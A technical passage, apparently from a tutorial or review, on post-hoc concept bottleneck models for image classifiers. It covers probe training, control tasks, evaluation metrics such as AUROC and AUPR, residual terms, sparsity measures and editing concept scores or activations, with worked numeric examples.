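Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, extended the use of text vectors to other image networks. They ran the same images through the network and through CLIP's image encoder, then fitted a linear map from one set of features to the other by least squares:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|W^\top z_i + b - f_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

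Here $z_i$ is the network's activation for image $x_i$, and $f_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i)$ is CLIP's. A concept's score is the cosine similarity between the mapped activation, $W^\top z + b$, and the concept's text vector, $t$. This text vector is the average of CLIP's vectors for several phrases, such as "a photo of the large {}" and "art of the {}", with the concept's name in place of {}.

The result is still close to a linear probe. The inner product of the mapped activation with $t$ is

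$$(W^\top z + b)\cdot t = z \cdot (Wt) + b \cdot t,$$

so apart from the division by the vectors' lengths, the concept has the direction $Wt$ in the original network's space. Adding a concept only requires encoding another phrase.

Fitting the map takes many images but no labels. Moayeri and colleagues used the ImageNet training set, which has over a million images, but got roughly the same result with about a fifth of them.

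The method can classify images without labelled examples by treating each class name as a concept and choosing the one most similar to the image. In a test with 17 broad categories, image networks trained without labels reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

A more direct test used RIVAL10, a dataset with ten classes and human labels for 28 attributes. The concept scores from a standard ImageNet network had an average AUROC of 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. A linear classifier that used only these scores identified the class correctly 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for one that used the true attribute labels. Class accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the concept scores are right, because middling scores can support a classifier almost as accurate as one given perfect concepts.

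The method did badly on digits, where most of the networks barely beat guessing. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ImageNet may not encode what distinguishes one digit from another, in which case no map could recover it. Among the RIVAL10 attributes, parts of objects had nearly perfect scores and colours had the worst, even though most of the networks beat CLIP at naming patches of a single colour. Colour may be harder in a photograph because the background has colours too. In one example, the concept classifier mistook a truck under a blue sky for a ship, and "blue" was the concept that counted most towards "ship".

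Moayeri and colleagues also tried training the map to classify ImageNet images correctly instead of matching CLIP's features. Accuracy rose by about 5% on tasks similar to ImageNet but fell by about 11% on unrelated ones. Matching the features is safer because a concept list usually contains things that are not class names.

### Labels from another model

The remaining route is to have another model label the task images and then train a probe on these surrogate labels. Oikarinen and colleagues use CLIP to label the images. For $N$ images and $M$ concepts, they compute an $N \times M$ matrix $P$, where each entry is the inner product of CLIP's vectors for one image and one concept. They then train a linear probe on the black box so that its scores for each concept correlate with that concept's column of $P$.

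Let $q_k$ be the list of the probe's scores for concept $k$ on all $N$ images, and $P_{:,k}$ the corresponding column of CLIP's similarities. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which the bars below denote. They cube every entry and minimise

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\bar{q}_k^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_{:,k}^{\,3}}{\|\bar{q}_k^{\,3}\|\,\|\bar{P}_{:,k}^{\,3}\|}.$$

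Each fraction is the cosine similarity between the two cubed lists. Cubing makes the clearest examples count most. A score three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27, while a score one standard deviation above stays at 1. This helps because when ordinary images differ slightly in CLIP similarity, the difference is mostly noise. But because of the rescaling, a score only indicates whether an image has more or less of the concept than other images in the dataset, not the probability that the concept is present.

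The probe also learns CLIP's mistakes. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, object that concept scores from such methods often don't match the image, and that the label-free bottleneck included concepts no picture can show, such as "loud music". They instead use Grounding DINO, a model that takes a phrase and draws boxes around the matching parts of an image, each with a confidence value. For each image, they give it the concepts that a language model listed for the image's class. They discard boxes below a confidence threshold, then label a concept 1 if any of its boxes remain and 0 otherwise. They drop concepts that never get a box.

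Because the labels are yes-or-no, Srivastava and colleagues can train the probe with the same cross-entropy loss as in the second route. They also add crops of the images to the training set. A crop around a bird's beak, for example, keeps only the beak label, so the probe can rely less on the rest of the picture.

This method can still mislabel images because the detector only looks for concepts on the list for the image's true class. If "water" is on the list for otters but not for grizzly bears, a photo of a grizzly in a river gets the label 0 for water. The labels therefore partly encode the class, and a probe can predict them well by recognising the class. Running the detector for every concept on every image would avoid this, but it would take far longer.

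A builder can also ask a general vision-language model whether each concept is present, as De Santis and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) includes a version of this method as a baseline and compares several labelling methods with human annotations. It found that the choice of image encoder noticeably affected the quality of the concepts. With any of these methods, a systematic error in the labels becomes an error in the probe, and testing on more labels from the same model won't reveal it.

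### Linear and nonlinear probes

All of these routes can end in a linear probe. When there are labels to train on, the builder can also choose a nonlinear probe. The usual kind, a multilayer perceptron, has a layer of hidden units between the activation and the score:

$$q(z) = \sigma\big(v \cdot \max(0,\; Uz + a) + b\big).$$

The extra layer can find patterns that a linear probe can't. Suppose a concept is present when the activation is $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ and absent when it is $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$. No straight line separates the two cases. Two hidden units can separate them, because $\max(0, z_1 - z_2) + \max(0, z_2 - z_1)$ equals 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

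A network may well store some concepts in a form that a linear probe can't read, which is the main argument for nonlinear probes. Laguna and colleagues used linear probes in their main experiments, but found that edits made through a nonlinear probe improved predictions on the animal photographs more than edits made through a linear one.

The argument against flexible probes is that they may learn the concept during their own training. Activations often preserve much of the input. If an activation preserved everything about an X-ray, a large enough probe with enough training data could learn to diagnose fluid in the lungs from scratch, even if the original network had never learned to recognise it. The probe's high accuracy would then come from its own training rather than from a concept the network had learned.

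### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they randomly gave each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag the same in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

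| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorising random tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input and the hidden layer during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't help here. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units worked much better, with almost no loss of accuracy. A penalty on large weights also helped when Hewitt and Liang chose its strength carefully.

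Selectivity can also change the choice of layer. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may be only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

Hewitt and Liang assume that a probe's success on the control task comes entirely from its own learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method prompts a language model to perform the task, instead of using a separate classifier. In the paper's other tests, this method was the least able to learn a task on its own, yet it reached 74% on the control task's random tags, which would make it the least selective. The paper's explanation is that activations can contain information that helps with the control task. For example, an activation that identifies the word "bank" makes it easier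 to learn that word's tag, even if the tag is arbitrary. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that the probe learned the task itself, but doesn't prove it.

As a control, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained their probes on shuffled labels and tested them on the true ones, and accuracy fell to about 50%. They take this as evidence that the probes do not learn the concept themselves, but any probe, however flexible, should score about 50% in this test, because nothing in shuffled training labels can help it predict the true ones. Hewitt and Liang's control is more demanding because it uses the same random rule in training and testing, so a probe that can memorise the rule gets a high score.

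*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends selectivity as a check, and researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut that worries them. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels. On average, the real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the controls by 0.263 in a Qwen model and 0.284 in a Llama model, so the real probes detected more than position.

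The builder could do the same for images, shuffling the "striped" labels within each class to test whether a probe detects stripes or only recognises the class. This requires labels for individual images. In the animal dataset, every zebra has the same label, so shuffling within the class changes nothing, and the data can't be used to distinguish a stripe detector from a zebra detector.

### Shrinking the probe

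Giving a probe fewer weights also limits what it can learn. Abdelwahab and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and kept only the top 20, 40 or 80 directions, so that a linear probe needs just one weight for each. For the concept "ambition", the accuracy at each model's last layer was as follows.

| Model | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | All weights |
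|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% (4,096 weights) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 82% | 86% | 90% (2,304 weights) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 75% | 80% | 85% | 89% (896 weights) |

A probe with 80 weights can't memorise the roughly 8,300 training texts, so memorisation is unlikely to explain these results. The probe could still be relying on a shortcut such as word choice, which a small probe can learn as easily as a large one.

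Konz and colleagues shrank their probes differently. Halfway through training, they set all but the few largest weights to zero and trained only the remaining ones. This made their probe for "snake" considerably less accurate. They also traced which of the network's training images most influenced the probe's output. For the small probes, nearly all of these images had a honeycomb texture resembling snake scales. Shrinking had changed what the probe responded to, so a small probe isn't simply a more trustworthy version of a large one.

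### Which numbers to report

The basic number to report for each concept is the AUROC on held-out images. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and 0.5 always means chance. Accuracy is misleading when a concept is rare, because a probe that never detects a fracture is 98% accurate if 2% of patients have one.

But AUROC can also be misleading for rare concepts, because it doesn't measure what share of a probe's flags are right. Suppose a probe with an AUROC of about 0.74 flags 60% of the images that have a concept and 25% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 images have the concept, the probe flags 300 correctly and 125 wrongly, so 71% of its flags are right. If only 20 have it, the probe flags 12 correctly and 245 wrongly, so about 5% are right, even though the AUROC is the same.

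The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) captures this difference. Precision is the share of flagged images that have the concept, and recall is the share of images with the concept that the probe flags. The AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. Random scores give an AUPR about equal to the share of images that have the concept, so results should include that share as well.

Laguna and colleagues give both numbers for their linear probes, averaged over the concepts in each dataset.

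| Dataset | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 0.991 | 0.979 |
| Simulated data | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| CIFAR-10, with labels from CLIP | 0.713 | 0.802 |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | 0.743 | 0.170 |

The X-ray probe has a slightly higher AUROC than the CIFAR-10 probe but a far lower AUPR (0.170), presumably because most findings are rare among the patients. With an AUPR this low, most of the probe's flags would be false alarms at typical thresholds, so a doctor couldn't rely on them, although the scores could still help rank patients.

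The AUPR can also distinguish models with similar AUROCs. A concept bottleneck model trained on the same X-rays had an AUROC of 0.744, practically the same as the probe's, but its AUPR of 0.224 was about a third higher.

The average error of the predicted probabilities can also hide the problem. Laguna and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.046 for the X-ray probe. This score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, so zero is perfect. For a finding that 5% of patients have, a probe that gave every patient a probability of 5% would do almost as well, scoring 0.0475.

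The test set also has to be large enough. For one of their two concepts, Konz and colleagues had only 20 validation images, so a single image changed the accuracy by five percentage points. Probes on several retrained networks had identical accuracy, which they attribute to the small number of images.

Graded concepts, such as the severity of joint-space narrowing, need different measures, such as correlation. In the comparison that made Koh and colleagues doubt probes, the best linear probes on an ordinary knee X-ray network had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' grades, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. The probes' 9% error rate on the bird attributes is low partly because it includes all the easy cases where an uncommon attribute is absent. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and leaves out correctly predicted absences, the probes reached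 0.77 and the bottleneck models 0.92.

Koh and colleagues also probed a self-explaining neural network, a design meant to learn interpretable features without concept labels. The probe's typical error on the knee variables was 0.68, the same as for the ordinary network.

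## Building a classifier on the concept scores and reading its explanations

In a post-hoc concept bottleneck, the concept head replaces the original head and computes each answer from the concept scores alone.

### Fitting the head

The builder runs the frozen network and the frozen probe on the training images and saves the scores. If $s_{ik}$ is the score of image $i$ for concept $k$, a linear head gives class $r$ the logit

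$$\ell_{ir} = b_r + \sum_k w_{rk}\, s_{ik}.$$

Yuksekgonul and colleagues choose the weights and constants that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(\ell_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{MR}\sum_{r,k}\Big(\alpha\,|w_{rk}| + (1-\alpha)\,w_{rk}^2\Big),$$

where $y_i$ is the target class, $M$ is the number of concepts and $R$ is the number of classes. The first part is the cross-entropy loss, this time for classes instead of concepts. The second part, the elastic-net penalty, keeps the weights small and sets many of them to zero.

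The zeros come from the absolute values. Their penalty grows by the same amount for every unit of weight, so a concept that reduces the loss by less than this amount per unit gets a weight of exactly zero. The squared term adds less per unit as a weight shrinks, so that term alone would leave many small weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, which makes the absolute values dominate.

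The squared term matters mainly for concepts that nearly always occur together, such as "stripes" and "black and white". Suppose the head puts a total weight of 2 on this pair. The absolute values add up to 2 however the weight is divided, but the squares add up to 4 if one concept gets all of it and to 2 if each gets half. The squared term therefore favors an even split, but only weakly, because $\alpha$ is 0.99. As a result, a concept can be missing from an explanation just because a near-duplicate got the weight instead.

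The probe stays frozen during this step because the classification loss might otherwise change the "water" score to track anything that separates otters from bears, even though the score would still be called "water".

### Reading the contributions

Since the logit is a sum, its terms explain the decision. Concept $k$ contributes its weight times its score, $w_{rk}s_{ik}$, to class $r$. For the photo of the bear in the river, suppose the trained classifier's grizzly logit is 3 × "muscular body" − 2 × "water", with no constant.

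| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution to grizzly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscular body | 0.378 | 3 | +1.13 |
| Water | 0.731 | −2 | −1.46 |
| Sum | | | −0.33 |

The sigmoid of −0.33 is 0.42, so the concept head gives grizzly a probability of 0.42 and predicts otter. The original network also predicted otter, with a probability of 0.38 for grizzly. In the concept head, the water outweighed the bear's build. This fully explains how the head turned the scores into a prediction, but it is only a guess about how the original network reached its own.

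The weights describe a class in general, while the contributions describe one decision. In the ImageNet model of De Santis and colleagues, "modem" and "radio" share concepts about ports, switches and antennas, but indicator lights count towards a modem and control knobs towards a radio. Contributions are more useful for tracing a mistake. When the same group's skin model wrongly diagnosed a basal cell carcinoma, the explanation included "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which the image did not contain. Setting that concept to zero changed the answer to the correct class.

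The sign of a contribution depends on which score counts as zero, so readers of an explanation need to know its baseline. "Muscular body" contributes +1.13 even though the probe's score of 0.378 means a muscular body is unlikely, because any score above zero counts in favour of grizzly. Srivastava et al. and De Santis et al. standardise the scores before fitting the head, so that zero means average for the training images. If the average score were 0.5 for both concepts, the contributions would be 3 × (0.378 − 0.5) = −0.37 and −2 × (0.731 − 0.5) = −0.46, and the head would add a constant of 0.5. The total would still be −0.33, but "muscular body" would count against grizzly because its score is below average.

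### True labels or the network's answers

The target $y_i$ can be the true class or the original network's output. Yuksekgonul, Srivastava, De Santis and their colleagues all use the true class, which is the right choice for building a good classifier but doesn't necessarily produce a good description of the original network. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Now You See Me (CME)* that a concept bottleneck model solves the same task as the network without trying to approximate it.

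Their own method fits a decision tree or a logistic regression to the network's predicted classes, so the result imitates the network. Xiong and colleagues also fit a linear concept head to the black box's predictions. *DiConStruct* (2024) trains the same bottleneck design on true labels to get a classifier and on the black box's scores to get an explainer.

The two targets can move the head's predictions in opposite directions. The bear photo's true class is grizzly, so training on true labels raises the head's probability for grizzly from 0.42 towards 1. Training on the network's probability lowers it slightly, towards 0.38. Probabilities are also more informative targets than the answer "otter" alone, because 0.38 shows that the network was unsure.

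Some methods mix the two. *AnyBottle* uses a black-box teacher's outputs to choose its concepts but fits the final head to the true labels, so its mistakes can differ from the teacher's.

### Measuring fidelity

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of held-out inputs on which the concept head and the original network give the same answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\text{concept}} = \hat{y}_i^{\text{original}}\big].$$

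This needs no true labels, so a hospital could compute it on every scan it has.

Comparing accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring how often the concept head agrees with the network. Suppose each classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. They agree on every image if they make the same 100 mistakes with the same wrong answers, but on only 800 if their mistakes fall on entirely different images.

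If the test images are labelled, the builder should also compute agreement on the network's mistakes alone, since these are often the cases that most need explaining. A head that matches the network on all 900 correct answers and 50 of the 100 wrong ones has 95% agreement overall but only 50% on the mistakes. A head trained on true labels is likely to have this weakness because its training penalises it for copying mistakes. Reporting the average difference in probability (0.04 for the bear photo) also helps, because two models can agree on the class but differ greatly in confidence.

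Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *AnyCBMs*, build the imitation into the design. One small network, $\psi_c$, maps the activation $z$ to concepts, and another, $\psi_y$, maps the concepts back to an activation in the original network. The remaining original layers then compute the answer. If $\varphi$ stands for the original layers that the detour bypasses, the aim is

$$\psi_y(\psi_c(z)) \approx \varphi(z).$$

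An exact match is generally impossible if the concepts are strictly yes-or-no, because $k$ such concepts allow at most $2^k$ different rebuilt activations. The loss in performance was still small. AUROC for classifying bird species was 90.3% with the rebuilt activations and 90.5% with the original ones. For telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, it was 99.6% and 99.8%, respectively.

Dominici and colleagues report these task scores rather than agreement, but another of their experiments provides indirect evidence of fidelity. They trained a black box on coloured digits and the concept layers on grey ones.

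| Model | Accuracy on coloured digits | Accuracy on grey digits |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 98.6% | 89.7% |
| Black box with concept detour | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| Ordinary bottleneck trained on grey digits | 74.4% | 99.3% |

The combined model performed better where the black box performed better, as a good copy would. But matching overall scores don't establish that the two models make errors on the same images.

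### The price in accuracy, and the residual term

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the original networks with two versions of their bottleneck.

| Dataset and measure | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| CUB birds (accuracy) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
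| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |

Classifiers using only the concept scores came close to the original network's accuracy on HAM10000 and CUB, which had specialist concept lists, but not on the CIFAR datasets, which had the general Broden list. The CUB figures are low partly because De Santis and colleagues started from a network that identifies 76.7% of the birds. Comparisons between papers should therefore use the gap to the original network rather than raw accuracy.

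The last column adds a residual term, a second linear predictor that reads the whole activation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first fit the concept head and freeze it, then train the residual to correct what is left:

$$\ell_r = b_r + \sum_k w_{rk}\,s_k + v_r \cdot z + c_r.$$

This recovers most of the lost accuracy. (The ISIC gain is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.056 over ten runs.)

The drawback is that part of the decision no longer passes through concepts. Suppose the residual for grizzly is $0.5z_1 + 0.25z_2$, which equals 1.0 for the bear photo. The logit rises from −0.33 to 0.67 and the probability to 0.66, so the model now correctly answers grizzly. But the concept contributions are unchanged and still favour otter, so the correct answer depends on a residual that no named concept explains.

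Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that on the CIFAR datasets the residual changed predictions mostly when the concept head was unsure, and only when it was wrong. They acknowledge that the residual may dominate if the concepts are inadequate. On CIFAR-100 the residual raises accuracy by 16 percentage points, to 68%, so at least 16 of every 68 correct answers, nearly a quarter, depend on it.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a direct measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score. It is the share of predictions that stay the same after replacing the residual with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. A score of 1 means that the residual never changes an answer. With 1,000 test inputs, the margin of error is about four percentage points at 95% confidence.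 (Debot and Marra give two points, but their formula yields 4.3.)

They tested several models with such side channels on celebrity faces and on adding two handwritten digits. The models trained only for accuracy scored low, even where the concepts were sufficient for the task. Penalising the difference between the predictions with and without the side channel helped, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. In a linear model that judges whether a celebrity looks young, accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, and the largest weights moved from unnamed inputs to concepts such as grey hair. The residual of Yuksekgonul and colleagues fits the same framework but wasn't tested. It may be less intrusive, because the concept head is trained first and accounts for what it can before the residual is added.

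A residual can also make up for the simplicity of a linear head. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. Debot and Marra point out that no linear formula in the two concepts can express this rule, even though the concepts contain all the information needed, so the residual supplies the missing combination. It is therefore worth trying a small decision tree as the head before adding a residual or more concepts.

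Residuals also interfere with corrections. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that when a user corrects a concept, the residual often stays the same and can keep pushing the prediction towards the old answer. They model the concepts and residual variables together as a multivariate Gaussian, so correcting a concept also shifts the residual variables correlated with it. Corrections stayed effective in their tests with this method, but the residual variables still have no names.

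### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have less need for a residual, mainly because they choose better concepts. PCBM-ReD, the method of Gong and colleagues, averages 86.97% over 11 image datasets without a residual, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP activations. PCBM-ReD is slightly ahead on CUB (84.80% against 84.54%) and furthest behind on HAM10000 (81.39% against 83.18%).

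This near-parity comes with a different kind of explanation. Gong and colleagues limit how many concepts have a nonzero score for each image, rather than how many have a nonzero weight for each class. A single decision still involves few concepts, but no short list of concepts defines a class.

The model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses five concepts per decision and computes the weights for each class from its name. Across seven datasets, it is on average 3.94 percentage points less accurate than a linear classifier on CLIP. The gap is small on ImageNet (81.9% against 83.9%) but large on CUB (75.0% against 84.5%). These accuracies may overstate what the concepts contribute, because the concept layers also train on the class labels and, as with VLG-CBM, the detector looks only for concepts from the image's own class. The scores can therefore carry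 extra information about the class, which researchers call leakage.

In language models, dropping the residual still lowers performance noticeably. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept-based model scored about 0.31 without a residual and 0.36 with one on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations. The developers kept the residual.

### Limiting the number of concepts

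Comparing the accuracy of two concept heads is unfair if one uses five concepts per class and the other uses hundreds. Srivastava and colleagues therefore introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[w_{rk} \neq 0].$$

The bear example has one output with two nonzero weights, so its NEC is 2. To reach an NEC of 5, the builder starts with a penalty so strong that almost all the weights are zero, relaxes it in steps, and stops when the average number of nonzero weights per output is close to 5. The builder then removes the smallest remaining weights to make the average exactly 5. Because NEC is an average, some classes may use more than five concepts.

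At an NEC of 5, with the same version of CLIP as the original network, four methods reached the following accuracies.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | 84.1% | 56.5% | 31.4% | 52.9% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 42.0% | 24.3% |
| VLG-CBM (Srivastava and colleagues) | 88.6% | 65.7% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| MM-CBM (Shi and colleagues) | 88.7% | 66.3% | 58.8% | 70.5% |

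The limit makes a large difference: with a less sparse head, the label-free bottleneck reached 65.1% on CIFAR-100.

If a head is trained without a limit on the number of concepts it uses, a list of its five most important concepts can leave out what decided the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free bottleneck's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.12% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5.

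NEC is a crude limit when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. De Santis and colleagues object that images of one class can look very different, as with peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field, so the class may need many concepts even if each image needs only a few. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), is based on individual decisions. It is calculated by adding up the absolute values of the contributions and counting how many of the largest are needed to reach a chosen share of the total, usually 95%. In the bear example, "water" accounts for 1.46 of 2.59, or 56%, so both concepts are needed to reach 95% and the NCC is 2.

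*AnyBottle* varies the number of concepts with the difficulty of the image. During training, it repeatedly cuts off the concept list at a random point, so the head learns to classify with any number of concepts from the top of the list. At test time, it adds concepts one at a time and stops once the predicted class is probable enough, so easy images get shorter explanations.

A short explanation can still mislead if the concept scores leak the class label. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, VLG-CBM's labelling method still gave nearly the original network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per decision.

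## Correcting a single prediction by editing its concepts

A person who notices that the probe has scored a concept incorrectly can correct it and get a new prediction in two ways. In a score edit, the person overwrites the concept score, and the concept head, which replaces the original head, computes the new prediction. In an activation edit, a search algorithm changes the activation until the probe outputs the desired concepts, and the original head computes the new prediction. Score edits are simpler, but they correct only the concept head's prediction, not the original network's.

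### Editing a concept score

For the photo of the bear in the river, the concept head's logit for grizzly is 3 × "muscular body" − 2 × "water", which gives a probability of 0.42. The user can see that the bear is muscular and changes the "muscular body" score from 0.378 to 1. The logit becomes 3 − 1.46 = 1.54, and the probability of grizzly rises to 0.82.

The "water" score of 0.73 is also a little low, since the river is plainly there. The result depends on which of the two scores the user corrects.

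| Corrected concept | "Muscular body" | "Water" | Probability of grizzly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.378 | 0.731 | 0.42 |
| Muscular body | 1 | 0.731 | 0.82 |
| Water | 0.378 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Correcting only "water" makes the prediction worse, even though the correction is accurate. Water counts as evidence for an otter in the head, and the "muscular body" score is still too low to outweigh it.

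The right replacement value for a concept isn't always obvious. Many concept heads take logits instead of probabilities, and the logit of a probability of 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its logits on the training data, and an absent one to the 5th percentile. These values are extreme, but the head was trained on similar ones.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with setting the probability to 0 or 1 and with setting it to 0.05 or 0.95, using the CUB bird photographs. The measure was the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of corrected concepts, which is roughly the average accuracy over the course of the corrections. When the most uncertain concepts were corrected first, the choice of rule made little difference for an ordinary bottleneck model,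 which scored between 95.1% and 95.5% under all three.

### Editing the activation

Laguna and colleagues edit the network's own activation. If $a'$ is the list of wanted concept values, the edited activation is

$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(q(\tilde z), a'\big) + d(z, \tilde z).$$

The first term is the concept loss, which is large when the probe's scores at the candidate $\tilde z$ differ from the target values. The second term is the distance between the candidate and the original activation. The search starts at $z$ and moves in small steps that reduce the total. The original head then computes the new prediction, $g(z')$.

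The formula balances how closely the probe's outputs match the user's chosen values against how far the activation moves, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. Ideally, it would find the nearest activation that gives an exact match, but a sigmoid never quite reaches 1.

Suppose the user wants the "muscular body" logit to be 1.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.82. The probe computes this logit as $z_1 - 1.5$, so $z_1$ has to be 3. The shortest move from $(1, 2)$ is to $(3, 2)$, where the original head's logit is $2 \times 3 - 2 - 0.5 = 3.5$ and the probability of grizzly is 0.97.

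However, the same move lowers the "water" logit from 1 to $-0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 2 = -0.2$, so the "water" score falls from 0.73 to 0.45, although the river is still in the photo. To keep the "water" logit at 1, $z_2$ has to rise to 3.5. At $(3, 3.5)$ the head's logit is 2 and the probability of grizzly is 0.88. The shorter move gave a higher probability because it also lowered the "water" score, and water counts against grizzly in this network.

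Laguna and colleagues guard against this by including every listed concept in $a'$. The corrected concepts get the user's values and the others keep the probe's current scores. The search therefore favors edits that preserve those scores, but concepts that aren't on the list can still change.

The role of $\lambda$ is easiest to see with squared losses. If only "muscular body" matters, the search minimises

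$$\lambda(\tilde z_1 - 3)^2 + (\tilde z_1 - 1)^2,$$

and the minimum is at $\tilde z_1 = (3\lambda + 1)/(\lambda + 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the search stops halfway, at $(2, 2)$, and grizzly gets 0.82. With $\lambda = 9$, it stops at $(2.8, 2)$, and grizzly gets 0.96.

Laguna and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.8$ by default and tried values from 0.2 to 3.2. Higher values improved predictions more, as expected when every correction is a true label. A high $\lambda$ would also give more weight to a user's mistaken corrections.

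An edit can also push the activation to a value the network never produces. On simulated data, edited activations mostly stayed among the original ones at $\lambda = 0.2$, but many fell visibly outside them at 0.4, which is half the default. The original head was not trained on such activations, so its predictions from them are less reliable.

The choice of distance measure also affects how much the edits help. The main experiments used ordinary (Euclidean) distance. With a cosine-based distance, edits to an untuned network helped noticeably less, and on animal photographs they slightly reduced its AUROC.

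The procedure doesn't check whether the user's edits are correct. In one example, Laguna and colleagues started with a correctly classified grizzly and edited its concepts until the network predicted polar bear.

### Measuring how much edits help

Laguna and colleagues define a network's intervenability as the average fall in prediction loss when someone edits its concepts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(g(z), y) - \mathcal{L}(g(z'), y)\big].$$

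The average is over inputs and over the edits chosen by some rule, such as replacing a random selection of scores with the true labels. The same definition applies to a concept bottleneck, using the concept head's answers before and after a score edit. The value is positive when edits help on average and negative when they hurt.

With cross-entropy, the loss on the bear photo is $-\ln 0.378 = 0.974$ before any edit. The activation edit that preserves the water reduces it to 0.127, a gain of 0.847. The edit that partly removes the river reduces it to 0.030, a gain of 0.944. Intervenability is therefore higher for the worse edit here, because it measures only the effect on the answer, not unwanted changes to other concepts.

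A value near zero can have several causes. Laguna and colleagues point out that the concepts may be irrelevant to the answer, or that the activation may already encode them so well that the true values add nothing. The probe may also be too inaccurate for its edits to be informative.

An average can also hide corrections that do damage. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, separate the useful gain from the harm. If $\Delta$ is the change in loss caused by a correction, then

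$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, -\Delta)], \qquad \text{harm} = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, \Delta)].$$

When the corrections are true labels, intervenability is the gain minus the harm. In the score-edit example, correcting "muscular body" lowers the loss by 0.68 and correcting "water" raises it by 0.35. Averaged over these two corrections, the gain is 0.34, the harm is 0.17 and the intervenability is 0.17.

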